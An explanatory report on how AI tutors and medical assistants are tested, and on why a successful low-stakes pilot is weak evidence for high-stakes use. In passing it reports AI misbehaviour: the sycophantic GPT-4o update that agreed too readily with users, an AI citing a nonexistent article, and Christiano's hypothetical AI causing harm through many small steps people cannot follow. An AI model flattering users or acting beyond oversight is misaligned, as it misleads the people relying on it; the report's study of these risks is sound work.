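# Testing AI tutors and medical assistants where errors are modest and where they are serious

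## What are AI tutors and medical assistants, and what makes an error modest or serious?

An AI tutor teaches or coaches a student through conversation. It runs on a large language model, which is software that has learned to write answers from enormous amounts of text, as in chatbots such as ChatGPT. An AI medical assistant uses the same kind of model to advise a health worker or a patient on diagnosis, tests or treatment. A tutor's mistake can usually be corrected in the next lesson, but a missed diagnosis sometimes harms the patient before anyone corrects it. This is one reason a successful classroom pilot is weak evidence for relying on AI in dangerous decisions.

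Shortages explain much about where people first try these systems. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) reports that intensive tutoring helps students catch up but takes tutors, time and money that many schools lack. The gap in health care is wider. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* (Brey, Gitau and colleagues, 2026) cites a projected worldwide shortfall of roughly 10 million health workers by 2030 and notes that a rural nurse might treat more than 70 patients in a day. Software that checks a consultation for about four US cents is an obvious thing to try there, but the same shortage leaves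 fewer colleagues who might catch the software's mistakes.

### What the user sees

A thirteen-year-old on a maths website might add 1/2 and 1/3 and pick 2/5 as the answer. The site would mark it wrong and open a chat window with a question about whether she could write both fractions in sixths, without giving her the right answer, 5/6.

Students in five UK secondary schools had conversations much like this in May and June 2025, in a trial that the LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025) describe in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. Eedi is a mathematics platform, and LearnLM is a Google model tuned for teaching. The model received the question, the student's wrong answer, the misconception that probably lay behind it, and an instruction not to reveal the solution. A qualified teacher read each draft and approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw it. The teachers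 sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, and a later review found five factual errors among all the drafts. One draft made a very modest error, giving the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the teacher corrected the digit before sending it.

General-purpose chatbots often just give learners the answer. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of safety standards for products in English schools, therefore calls for a tutor to start with hints and show a full solution only after the learner has made a genuine attempt.

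The medical example comes from Kenya, where much of the primary care is delivered by clinical officers, mid-level practitioners who train for about three years and see patients without a doctor present. In clinics run by the company Penda Health in and around Nairobi, the officer types notes into the electronic record as usual. Software called AI Consult sends those notes, without the patient's identity, to a model from OpenAI. The screen then shows green if the model finds no problem, yellow for a smaller gap, or red for a critical concern. The officer never has to ask a question and may ignore the advice. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold until a yellow box noted his high heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh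 through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect.

### Degrees of human involvement

In both of these examples a professional stands between the model and the person it is supposed to help. Other products dispense with that, and the labels "AI tutor" and "AI medical assistant" do not reveal which arrangement is in use. The National Student Support Accelerator's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a Stanford research brief, distinguishes a human tutor working alone, a human tutor with AI support, an AI tutor with human support, and AI only. Medical regulators draw similar lines. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), from the forum where national device regulators agree on common terms, grades software by whether its output can affect care before a person has acted on it. Put together, the two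 schemes give four arrangements that fit schools and clinics alike:

- The AI helps a professional who does the work, as AI Consult does.
- The AI drafts the work and a professional approves each piece before it takes effect, as on Eedi.
- The AI acts by itself while a professional watches and can step in.
- The AI acts alone, with only the pupil or the patient at the other end.

Some systems fall into more than one of these categories. IMDRF gives the example of software that files findings on its own when it classifies them as normal and sends only the abnormal ones to a clinician.

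How much a human in the loop helps also depends on what that person knows. IMDRF counts software as non-autonomous whenever a user weighs its output before deciding, even if that user is a worried parent with a chatbot. The ladder in Brey and colleagues handles this better because it ranks arrangements by who uses the AI: a specialist at the top, then a generalist doctor, then telemedicine, then a frontline clinician or community health worker (a person with little formal clinical training who gives basic care and refers patients), and at the bottom the patient alone. Each step down costs less per visit but generally leaves someone less able to spot bad advice.

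Systems can also be sorted by the task they perform. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) sets out four levels of increasing autonomy: systems that supply information, systems that reorganise existing records, systems that support decisions, and agents that carry out tasks under supervision. The survey ties each level to the evidence it requires, on the view that a test sufficient for a reference tool is not sufficient for an agent.

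### Four properties of an error

In this report, "stakes" means how much harm one wrong decision can do before anyone notices and corrects it. That depends on how severe the error is, whether anyone can undo it, how soon someone notices it, and how many people the same error reaches.

Hospitals already score two of these. In a method called failure modes and effects analysis, a team lists everything that could go wrong in a process and marks each failure from 1 to 10 for how likely it is, how likely it is to escape detection, and how severe the harm would be. The team then multiplies the three marks to get a total between 1 and 1,000. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *QI Essentials Toolkit* (2017) applies the method to dispensing medicines. It gives 10 × 5 × 5 = 250 to doses that stay in a patient's drawer after a doctor cancels the order, and 5 × 5 × 10 = 250 to staff who divert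 narcotics and then work while impaired. The totals match even though the second failure is less likely and has the highest possible mark for severity. Such totals are useful for deciding what to fix first, but less suited to deciding what to entrust to a machine, because a low likelihood can offset catastrophic harm.

Likelihood is also the hardest mark to assign for software. IMDRF finds no broad agreement on how to estimate the probability that software fails, and suggests setting it to 1, which means assuming the output is wrong and asking what follows. The definition of stakes above is based on the same assumption. How often a system errs is a separate question of reliability, which is how consistently the system is right across repeated tries, varied wordings and real users.

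IMDRF asks manufacturers whether a wrong output could lead to death or irreversible deterioration, whether harm would follow at once or long afterwards, and whether the software is a single point of failure, with nothing else in the process that would reveal the mistake. These questions cover the other factors fairly well, but the number of people an error reaches deserves more attention than it gets. A teacher who misunderstands fractions misleads one class, whereas a flaw in a model appears at the same time in every school that uses it, and an update can introduce it overnight. Benefits also grow with the number of users. An earlier Penda Health study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), estimated that AI Consult would avert diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at that one company, and a fault of equal size would affect as many visits.

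These properties have to be considered together. A prescription for ten times the right dose is a severe error, but nobody is harmed if the pharmacist catches it and sends it back. A slightly wrong explanation can leave a whole year group misunderstanding part of algebra if no teacher ever hears it. A setting is low-stakes when a small number of decisions can't make much difference, so people can find and fix errors before they add up.

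### Stakes belong to the decision

Stakes vary within both schools and clinics. A pupil using an AI tutor for homework may type that she wants to hurt herself, which is more serious than most of what a clinic handles in a day. The Department for Education expects learner-facing products to detect mentions of suicide or self-harm, alert the staff member responsible for safeguarding, and always direct the learner to human help. In a speech the department published, the education secretary linked the updated expectations to high-profile cases that had raised fears of a connection between unregulated conversational AI and self-harm.

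Some of a medical assistant's routine work, such as correcting the spelling and layout of a finished note, carries little risk. Summarising a patient's history is riskier, though it looks just as routine. A summary that omits a penicillin allergy can still read well, and the omission causes no harm until somebody prescribes penicillin. One interviewee in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), a study of AI agents in health care, warned that if AI wrote patient histories straight into permanent records without human oversight, the number of records alone would guarantee terrible mistakes.

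IMDRF discusses an intermediate case, software that searches health records for signs of prediabetes. The risk is fairly low because the finding is not urgent, routine care offers other chances to make it, and a wrong output is unlikely to cause irreversible harm. But the clinician sees only the patients the software flags, so anyone it misses could go unnoticed, possibly for years.

| Decision | Severity | Can anyone undo it? | When does someone notice? | Who else gets the same error? | Stakes |
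|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor gives a wrong hint about fractions | Slight | Yes, next lesson | Often within minutes | Pupils with the same misconception | Low |
| AI tutor judges that a pupil has mastered a topic and moves on | Moderate | Yes, with extra teaching | Weeks or months later | Whole year groups | Medium |
| AI tutor replies to a pupil who mentions self-harm | Possibly fatal | Not always | Perhaps never, if the pupil tells nobody else | Pupils who use similar words | High |
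| AI medical assistant corrects the layout of a finished note | Slight | Yes | When the clinician rereads it | Every note it handles | Low |
| AI medical assistant flags records for a prediabetes test | Moderate | Usually | Months or years later, for a missed patient | Patients with similar records | Medium |
| AI medical assistant advises a parent that a feverish infant can stay at home | Possibly fatal | Not always | Hours or days later, perhaps too late | Families who describe similar symptoms | High |

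These ratings are rough, and several would change in a different setting. For example, the error in the last row would be much less serious if a nurse called every such parent within two hours.

### How researchers test these systems

The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. For example, a model that correctly answers 900 of 1,000 questions from past medical licensing exams scores 90%. The test involves no patients, so the score measures how well the model answers questions, not what happens when a tired clinician uses it.

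A randomised trial measures that more directly. Researchers randomly assign who gets the AI, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average. In the Eedi trial, they randomly assigned each of 165 students to either pre-written hints or live tutoring by chat. In cluster randomisation, researchers assign whole groups at random instead of individuals. Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 with AI Consult and 51 without, and each patient was in the same group as the officer who saw them. If each officer had used the AI for only some patients, what they learned from it would have affected how they treated the others. The LearnLM Team had this problem because its tutors supervised the model in some sessions and taught alone in others. Three of the five tutors the team interviewed had picked up ideas from the model's drafts, which may have narrowed the measured difference.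 A drawback of cluster randomisation is that patients who see the same officer are all affected by that officer's habits, so they provide less information than the same number of unconnected patients.

Trials of tutoring use different tests, so researchers compare results by dividing the difference between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. If the SD on a test is 15 points and the tutored group averages 5 points more, the effect is 0.33 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the untutored group to about its 63rd percentile. That is realistic for good human tutoring, since Stanford SCALE, an education research initiative, cites pooled analyses that put the average effect at 0.29 to 0.37 SD.

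Medical trials more often count events and report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In the Kenyan trial, treatment failed for 102 patients in the AI group and did not fail for 4,591, which gives odds of 0.0222. In the other group, it failed for 94 and did not fail for 4,560, which gives odds of 0.0206. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.08, where 1 would mean no difference. The published ratio is 0.77 because the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers. Adjustment can matter a lot when the groups are spread unevenly, and in this trial one clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other. NPR reported the adjusted ratio as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but the raw failure rate was 2.2% with the AI and 2.0% without it.

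A confidence interval shows how precise such an estimate is. If researchers repeated a trial many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. The Kenyan interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08. It includes 1, which would mean the AI made no difference, so the result is compatible with no effect as well as with a 45% cut in the odds of failure.

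Trials also differ in what they count as success. A process outcome measures how well someone did the work, such as an expert panel's rating of a treatment plan. A final outcome is what happened to the person, such as whether a patient recovered or died, or what a student can later do unaided. Process outcomes are far easier to collect, because every consultation can be rated, while only about one patient in fifty in the Kenyan trial had a treatment failure. But a better plan helps a patient only if the clinic has the drug, the patient takes it and the illness responds.

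## Why does success in a low-stakes pilot not justify relying on AI for dangerous decisions?

A pilot can go well because the AI made few mistakes or because people corrected its mistakes before they caused harm. In the second case, the pilot's success is weak evidence that the AI can be relied on for decisions where a single mistake can kill.

In 2021 Paul Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, gave a useful account of when correcting an AI system works. Alignment researchers try to build AI systems that aim at what people want. Christiano had far more powerful systems than tutors in mind, but his reasoning applies to any system that its developers can retrain.

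### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In a low-stakes setting, no handful of decisions matters much, so Christiano judges a system there by its average behaviour over a period much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it.

Suppose an AI tutor that has mostly taught eleven-year-olds moves to a class of fifteen-year-olds and explains quadratic equations badly. The developers collect and label the bad explanations, then retrain the model. Some pupils sit through poor lessons in the meantime, but the lessons improve without anyone having had to predict the problem. Christiano told the podcast host Daniel Filan that this kind of continual retraining can be enough if the measure of quality captures what people care about and each decision is sufficiently low-stakes.

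The formal version, which Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) restate in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, uses three quantities. The first, ρ, is the largest difference that any single decision can make to the outcome. The delay before developers can retrain the system on what happened is k, counted in decisions, and T is the total number of decisions. With a perfect measure of quality, the system's total shortfall against an ideal one should grow no faster than

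ρ × k × √T

This is encouraging because the limit on the shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of decisions. Going from 10,000 decisions to 1,000,000 multiplies the number of decisions by 100 but the limit by only 10, so the limit per decision falls to a tenth. Mathematicians can prove such a limit for simple learning problems, but for neural networks Christiano offered only an informal argument that something similar should hold.

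The limit is useful only if ρ × k, roughly the damage the system can do before anyone retrains it, is small compared with everything at stake. A prescribing assistant that can kill someone with one decision has a very large ρ. It may be excellent by its tenth week, but a patient could die in the first.

Buhl and colleagues identify two steps in the argument that fail in a high-stakes setting. The first is the claim that a system with a small error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome, which is false by definition if a few errors are enough to cause one. The second is the claim that the error rate will stay small during use. Retraining was supposed to ensure that, but developers can retrain on an error only after it has happened. Christiano made a related point to Filan with an extreme example. The average performance of an AI would look superb even if it started killing people on one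 decision in a quadrillion, as long as it behaved well on the rest.

A pilot is low-stakes because of its setting, so the same software may not be low-stakes elsewhere. An AI tutor's good record depends on the teachers, the timetable and the chance to correct mistakes in the next lesson, as well as on the tutor itself.

Christiano thought AI could be dangerous even in low-stakes settings. Retraining can fix only the errors that someone recognises. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change would take thousands of small steps, and argued that AI could still do enormous damage there if people could not understand the steps. He described to Filan a rich person who keeps issuing instructions, but nothing ever seems to happen and the person cannot find out whom to hold accountable.

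### Harm before correction

The same idea gives a formula that a school or clinic can fill in for itself:

harm before correction = decisions per day × error rate × days until someone notices and fixes the error × harm per error

The first three terms give the number of errors before the fix, and the last gives the harm each error causes. The table applies the formula to a tutor and a prescribing assistant that are used equally often and are equally accurate. All the figures are invented for illustration.

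| | AI tutor | Prescribing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 1% |
| Days until noticed and fixed | 7 | 30 |
| Errors before the fix | 70 | 300 |
| Average harm per error | 12 minutes of wasted study | 5 days of illness |
| Harm before correction | 14 hours | 36,000 hours |

At the same error rate, the medical assistant does about 2,600 times as much harm as the tutor, even if an hour of illness counts as no worse than an hour of wasted study. Slower detection accounts for a factor of about 4 and greater harm per error for a factor of 600. To match the tutor's total of 14 hours of harm, the assistant would have to err about once in 257,000 decisions instead of once in 100, so a pilot that showed it to be twice as accurate as the tutor would hardly matter.

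The formula's weakness is that it uses averages. An average of five days could mean that all 300 patients felt ill for most of a week, or that 299 were fine and one was disabled for four years. Christiano's ρ avoids this problem because it represents the most harm a single decision can do. For dangerous uses, it makes sense to repeat the calculation with the worst plausible harm in the last row.

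The number of days is probably the hardest term to estimate, because it depends on how easy the error is to recognize. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) describes a test in which chatbots judged how urgently a person needed help and stated how confident they were. The chatbots gave high confidence in 95.6% of 1,665 ratings, including all 23 that rated an emergency as less urgent, so a clinic that double-checked only the low-confidence answers would have missed all 23 errors.

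### What a pilot carries over

Some findings from a low-stakes pilot do remain useful in a more dangerous setting:

- **Usability.** If nurses overlook a warning because it sits in a corner of the screen, they will overlook it in an emergency too.
- **Common errors.** A pilot of 1,000 cases will almost certainly contain an error that strikes once in 100, though probably not one that strikes once in 10,000.
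- **Workflow.** The pilot shows how long people take to read the advice, who has to act on it, and what happens when the internet connection fails.

Finding problems early is a good reason to run a pilot, but people can easily mistake a pleasant tool for a reliable one. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried an AI system for reviewing research literature and rated its usability highly. Afterward, 22 of them said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking.

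### What a pilot leaves out

Pilots tend to start with routine cases, for good ethical reasons, so they include few of the patients for whom a mistake would be worst. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots, 50 at each of three levels of risk. Respiratory physicians then judged whether each answer was clinically acceptable.

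| Chatbot | Low-risk questions | High-risk questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 96% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 68% |
| Grok 4.1 | 88% | 58% |

In a pilot where 95% of the questions were low-risk and 5% high-risk, ChatGPT-5.5 would score about 95%. If a clinic then used it only for emergencies, the share of unacceptable answers would rise from 5% to 22%. These percentages are imprecise because each level had only 50 questions, and newer models may well do better at every level. But all three models did worse on dangerous questions than on easy ones, and an overall score hides that drop.

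A test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, found a steeper drop. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report that the tool chose the right level of urgency in 93% of responses to semi-urgent cases but only 48% of responses to emergencies. The 48% figure comes from only four written cases covering two conditions, asthma and a diabetic emergency, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) adds that the tool had to pick a letter from A to D and could not ask questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. In a supplementary test, the tool missed none of the textbook emergencies, such as stroke. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness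 is progressing. If so, a pilot could include several emergencies and still not reveal the problem.

Real services can build up reassuring records in much the same way. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that tools rated between 2% and 17.2% of cases as less urgent than they were, yet no study reported a serious adverse event caused by the AI. In one of those studies, the tool underrated the urgency of 14 of 126 cases. None of the 14 involved life-threatening symptoms, so the study doesn't show what would have happened to someone with a life-threatening illness.

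People also change after the pilot. At first they know the system is new and somebody is watching, so they read its output carefully. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their checking to the time they had, the apparent stakes and their confidence in the AI, and they did not always notice when they had become less careful. One started paying attention again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. A successful pilot raises confidence, so it can weaken the checking that helped make it successful. If clinicians catch 90% of errors during a pilot and 60% a year later, four times as many errors reach patients even though the model has not changed.

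A small pilot cannot show what happens when one model makes the same error everywhere. In spring 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it far too eager to agree with people. OpenAI later said that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Once OpenAI recognised the fault, it responded quickly, changing the model's instructions late on a Sunday night and starting a full rollback on the Monday (quoted in Willison, 2025). But a clinic might take months to trace a similar fault in its prescribing software.

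The episode also shows how retraining can go wrong. OpenAI thought its use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. Christiano's argument assumes a good measure of quality, but each round of retraining on a bad measure can make the system worse.

A pilot gives no direct evidence about anything it did not allow. In the Eedi trial, a teacher had to approve every message the model sent. The trial is good evidence about a model used that way, but it does not show how a conversation would develop after a pupil received a bad reply and answered it. Similarly, a pilot in which an assistant can only suggest prescriptions does not directly test what happens when it can issue them.

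### Can confidence grow by degrees?

A strong objection to this argument is that pilots are the only safe way to learn, because nobody can find out how a prescribing assistant behaves with real patients without trying it with some. A clinic can start with a few patients, watch closely, and treat each safe month as grounds for adding a few more.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how much trust this process earns, using self-driving vehicles as their example. An assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no dangerous fault at all. If it does have one, it fails in some unknown fraction q of cases. After n cases without a mishap, the chance that the next m cases also pass without one is

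[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] ÷ [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The numerator is the chance of getting through all n + m cases safely, and the denominator is the chance of getting through the first n safely. Since nobody knows q, the cautious assessor uses the value of q that gives the lowest result.

If P is 92%, 1,000 safe cases justify 95% confidence that the next 5,000 will be safe. If P is only 50%, they justify the same confidence for the next 200. With P at 50%, the worst possibility is a fault that causes a failure about once in 860 cases, because it has nearly a one-in-three chance of causing none during the pilot. An assessor who wants 95% confidence in the next 100,000 cases must already have a P of about 95% before the pilot, so the pilot adds almost nothing.

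A high P is hard to justify for a language model. Even the best of the three chatbots that Xiao and colleagues tested made major safety errors in 3.3% of its answers, so it is hard to believe that such a system has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues consider a high P plausible mainly for simple mechanisms, such as a monitor that brakes when a vehicle approaches an obstacle too fast. A clinic could similarly use a fixed rule that blocks any dose above a set limit. Safe operation would then build confidence in the rule, which would prevent poisoning when the model got a dose wrong.

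The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter driving. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) estimates how much evidence still counts after such a change. In its example, 1,000 failure-free cases in the old setting count as about 120 in the new one, given 90% confidence that the new setting is no more dangerous. Someone who moves an assistant from coughs and colds to chest pain knows that the new setting is more dangerous, so they cannot use this reasoning to claim even those 120 cases.

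*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk on autonomous systems, argues that using mishap-free testing to justify more testing exposes road users to undue risk, and that releasing updates in phases has the same problem. It proposes building up the safety case instead, meaning the whole structured argument for why the system should be safe. That seems right for medicine too, because a clinic is better off knowing why an assistant will not recommend a fatal dose than merely not having seen it recommend one.

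A successful pilot still justifies the next small step in a similar setting, with somebody ready to stop. A staged scheme could in time reach quite dangerous decisions if it gathered fresh evidence at each level of danger. People can also redesign the setting to limit sudden damage. Buhl and colleagues describe an AI that does research inside an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back a written report before its operators reset everything. The work is important, but the AI has few ways to do sudden damage. In a clinic, a pharmacist who must release each prescription provides a similar safeguard, as long as the pharmacist really checks. None of this justifies moving straight from a successful year of homework help to unsupervised prescribing.

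### Is tutoring really low-stakes?

The worked example assumed that people notice and fix a tutor's errors within a week. That is reasonable for a wrong hint about fractions, but much less so for a tutor that gets every fact right and does too much of the pupil's thinking. Because the homework is finished and correct, nobody notices the problem until the pupil has to work alone. Trials give this concern some support, having found lower grades among some students with access to an AI tutor.

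Under the formula, such a harm can grow quickly. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a tutor holds 1,000 sessions a day and gives too much help in 30% of them, that the pupil loses 12 minutes of learning each time, and that nobody notices for a school year of 180 days. Pupils would lose 10,800 hours of learning, which is more than 700 times the harm from the wrong hints and nearly a third of the prescribing assistant's total. This is the kind of slow deterioration Christiano warned about, in which no single session does much harm.

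The quickest measures are often the least informative. Christiano gave Filan the example of an AI that writes emails to its owner's friend. The owner could judge each email on reading it, wait for the friend's reply, or look back after three years and ask whether the friendship had grown. For a tutor, the equivalents are a pupil's rating of the session, the next class test, and what the pupil can do a year later. The last comes closest to what a school wants to know, but waiting for it delays any correction by a year.

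Skilled adults can also lose ability without anyone noticing. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a study of doctors who had worked extensively with AI that flags abnormalities during colonoscopies. Afterward, the share of their unaided examinations that found an adenoma (a type of growth) was 22%, down from 28%. Researchers discovered the decline because they examined the doctors' work without AI. A pupil who relies on AI to learn algebra has less skill to lose than an experienced doctor, but may never acquire it.

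Tutoring can therefore be low-stakes if someone regularly checks what pupils can do alone. In the example above, a short test without the tutor every 20 school days would cut the loss from 10,800 hours to about 1,200, if the school acted on the results at once.

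## How can an ability such as good teaching or clinical judgement be described and measured?

Buyers want to know whether a system teaches well or has sound clinical judgement before they choose it. Testing what pupils can do alone shows what they have learned, but only after weeks of lessons, and a clinic can't wait to see which patients recover. There is also no answer key for scoring either ability.

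A good tutor could respond in several ways to the girl who added 1/2 and 1/3 and got 2/5. The tutor might ask her to write both fractions in sixths, get her to draw them, or point out that 2/5 is less than the half she started with and wait for her reaction. Because there is no single correct reply, a computer cannot mark a tutor by matching its words against a model answer. *MMTutorBench* (2025), a test of AI maths tutors, starts from this difficulty.

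What counts as a good reply also depends on the case. The hint about sixths is useful the first time but useless if she has already tried it twice. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) gave its grading model the whole chat up to the message it was scoring, because the same message can deserve a different score in a different conversation. In medicine, "Go home and come back if it gets worse" is sensible advice for a family ten minutes from a hospital, but reckless if they live a day's walk away.

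Abilities are even harder to measure in language models, because a model can do well on one case and badly on another that looks almost the same. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on reworded questions from several standard tests, including a set of school maths problems called GSM8K. The median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the maths problems it had solved in the original wording, and solved at least one rewording of 64% of those it had failed. A head teacher who watches a new colleague explain fractions well can reasonably expect them to do so again the next day, but the same expectation is much less safe for a model.

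### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced this problem with personality, which, unlike height, cannot be measured directly. They call such a quality a construct. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are evidence about the construct it is supposed to measure.

One way to check whether a test measures the intended ability is to compare it with other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that several tests of the same ability should broadly agree (convergent validity), and should agree more with each other than with tests of something else (discriminant validity). A tutoring test that ranks models in the same order as a test of solving equations may be measuring algebra, and one in which longer replies always score higher is partly measuring length.

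*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from Oxford, examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks describe and measure abilities. The review narrowed 46,114 conference articles published between 2018 and 2024 to 445 benchmarks, which 29 specialists examined. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so many published rankings may partly reflect luck.

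These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately well. The review also predates the newest medical benchmarks. But the faults it describes are easy to find. Bean and colleagues give the example of maths questions from an exam that bans calculators, where the examiners chose numbers that are easy to handle. A model's score on those questions does not predict how well it will perform with awkward numbers. Similarly, its score on a medical test made of tidy textbook cases does not predict how well it will perform in a clinic where half the notes are incomplete.

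The review's first recommendation is to define the ability, state what the definition leaves out, and measure the ability's parts separately. For a maths tutor, "good teaching" might mean finding the misconception, choosing a next step the pupil can manage, and holding back the answer. This definition would make it clear that the test does not cover, for example, noticing that a pupil is upset.

### Criteria written by experts

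HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, is the best-known medical test of this kind. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each ending with a message that the model has to answer. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such tests, 262 physicians contributed. They wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. Another language model then judges, one criterion at a time, whether the reply meets it. The score is

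points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points available

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) works through a case in which a clinician asks for help with a haemophilia patient. The patient is bleeding into a joint, and their blood pressure is falling despite treatment with clotting factor.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
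| Tells the clinician to call for emergency help in the first sentence or two | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the clinician to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids to support blood pressure | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The reply earned −3 points out of a possible 25, or −12%. If it had opened with a sentence telling the clinician to call the rapid response team, it would have earned 17 points, or 68%. A difference of 80 percentage points for that one sentence seems about right, because the patient is bleeding to death.

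A test result can depend on how negative scores are handled. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official procedure as averaging the scores for all conversations, including negative ones, and then raising the average to zero if it is below zero. The scoring code that Ravichandran and colleagues print raises each negative score to zero before averaging, which could raise the result considerably on a set of conversations chosen for being hard. Ravichandran and colleagues, who work for Synduct, report a score of 0.68 for the company's medical assistant, DR. INFO, against a published 0.46 for OpenAI's GPT-5. If they ran the code as printed, the two scores are not comparable.

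Writing criteria is slow and expensive, but having a model do it can make grading less accurate. In one test cited by the survey, automated judges became about 27% more accurate when expert-written criteria replaced model-written ones. The automated judge also needs checking. HealthBench includes 60,896 grades that physicians gave to 29,511 replies, and other researchers can compare the judge's grades with those. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) did this before grading Google's AI summaries of medical searches. Physicians disagree with one another, however, which limits how good any such check can be.

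The original HealthBench no longer separates current models well. *InclusionMed* (2026), an open project that compares medical benchmarks, ran eight models on it and dropped it for that reason. The project kept HealthBench Professional, a harder successor with 525 cases, questions from clinicians and scores corrected for reply length. The table shows results for the ten models that did best across the project's five benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score in all four rows.

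| Kind of expertise | GPT-6 Astra | Median of ten models | Lowest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 82.0 | 69.1 | 51.3 |
| Clinical decision-making | 63.6 | 55.5 | 41.9 |
| Safety and ethics | 62.5 | 48.8 | 21.0 |
| Medical calculation | 56.3 | 47.0 | 27.6 |

A score of 63.6 means roughly that the average reply earned 63.6% of the available points, not that 63.6% of the replies were right. All ten models scored highest on communication, which is also what a user notices first.

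Tutoring benchmarks also use criteria. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests how AI tutors respond to students with challenging behaviour. A language model drafts its criteria from documented evidence of strategies that worked for the kind of student in question. A reply succeeds if it meets at least one criterion. The reasoning is that the criteria are alternatives, and a tutor that tried to satisfy all of them would give vague, overloaded replies. This rule suits teaching, where one good approach is enough, but it would be dangerous in medicine, because the haemophilia reply would have passed just for mentioning fluids.

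*MMTutorBench* scores six aspects of each reply, and one of them penalises a tutor for giving the full solution when the pupil needed only the next step. A model that is very good at solving problems could easily lose points on that aspect. A grader who reads only the tutor's reply cannot tell whether the pupil understood it. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* therefore adds a second score, from 1 to 5, for what the pupil did with the tutor's message. This is still much weaker evidence of learning than a test the following month would be.

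### Weighing errors by harm

Awarding points for good behaviour can hide a dangerous mistake if the rest of the reply is good enough. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) instead built a benchmark based on the harm that actions or omissions could cause, and they have since extended it to models from 2026. They took 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists electronically. For each case they listed what a doctor might plausibly do, from ordering a blood test to sending the patient to the emergency department, which gave 4,249 possible actions in total. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. A rating of 1 means that carrying out the action could cause severe harm, and 9 means that leaving it out could. Ratings near 5 are for actions that make little difference or could go either way.

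In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug. Her next dose was due in two weeks, and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling that dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the dose more slowly, with protective drugs beforehand. Both answers seem medically competent, which is why the benchmark needs specialists' ratings of each action.

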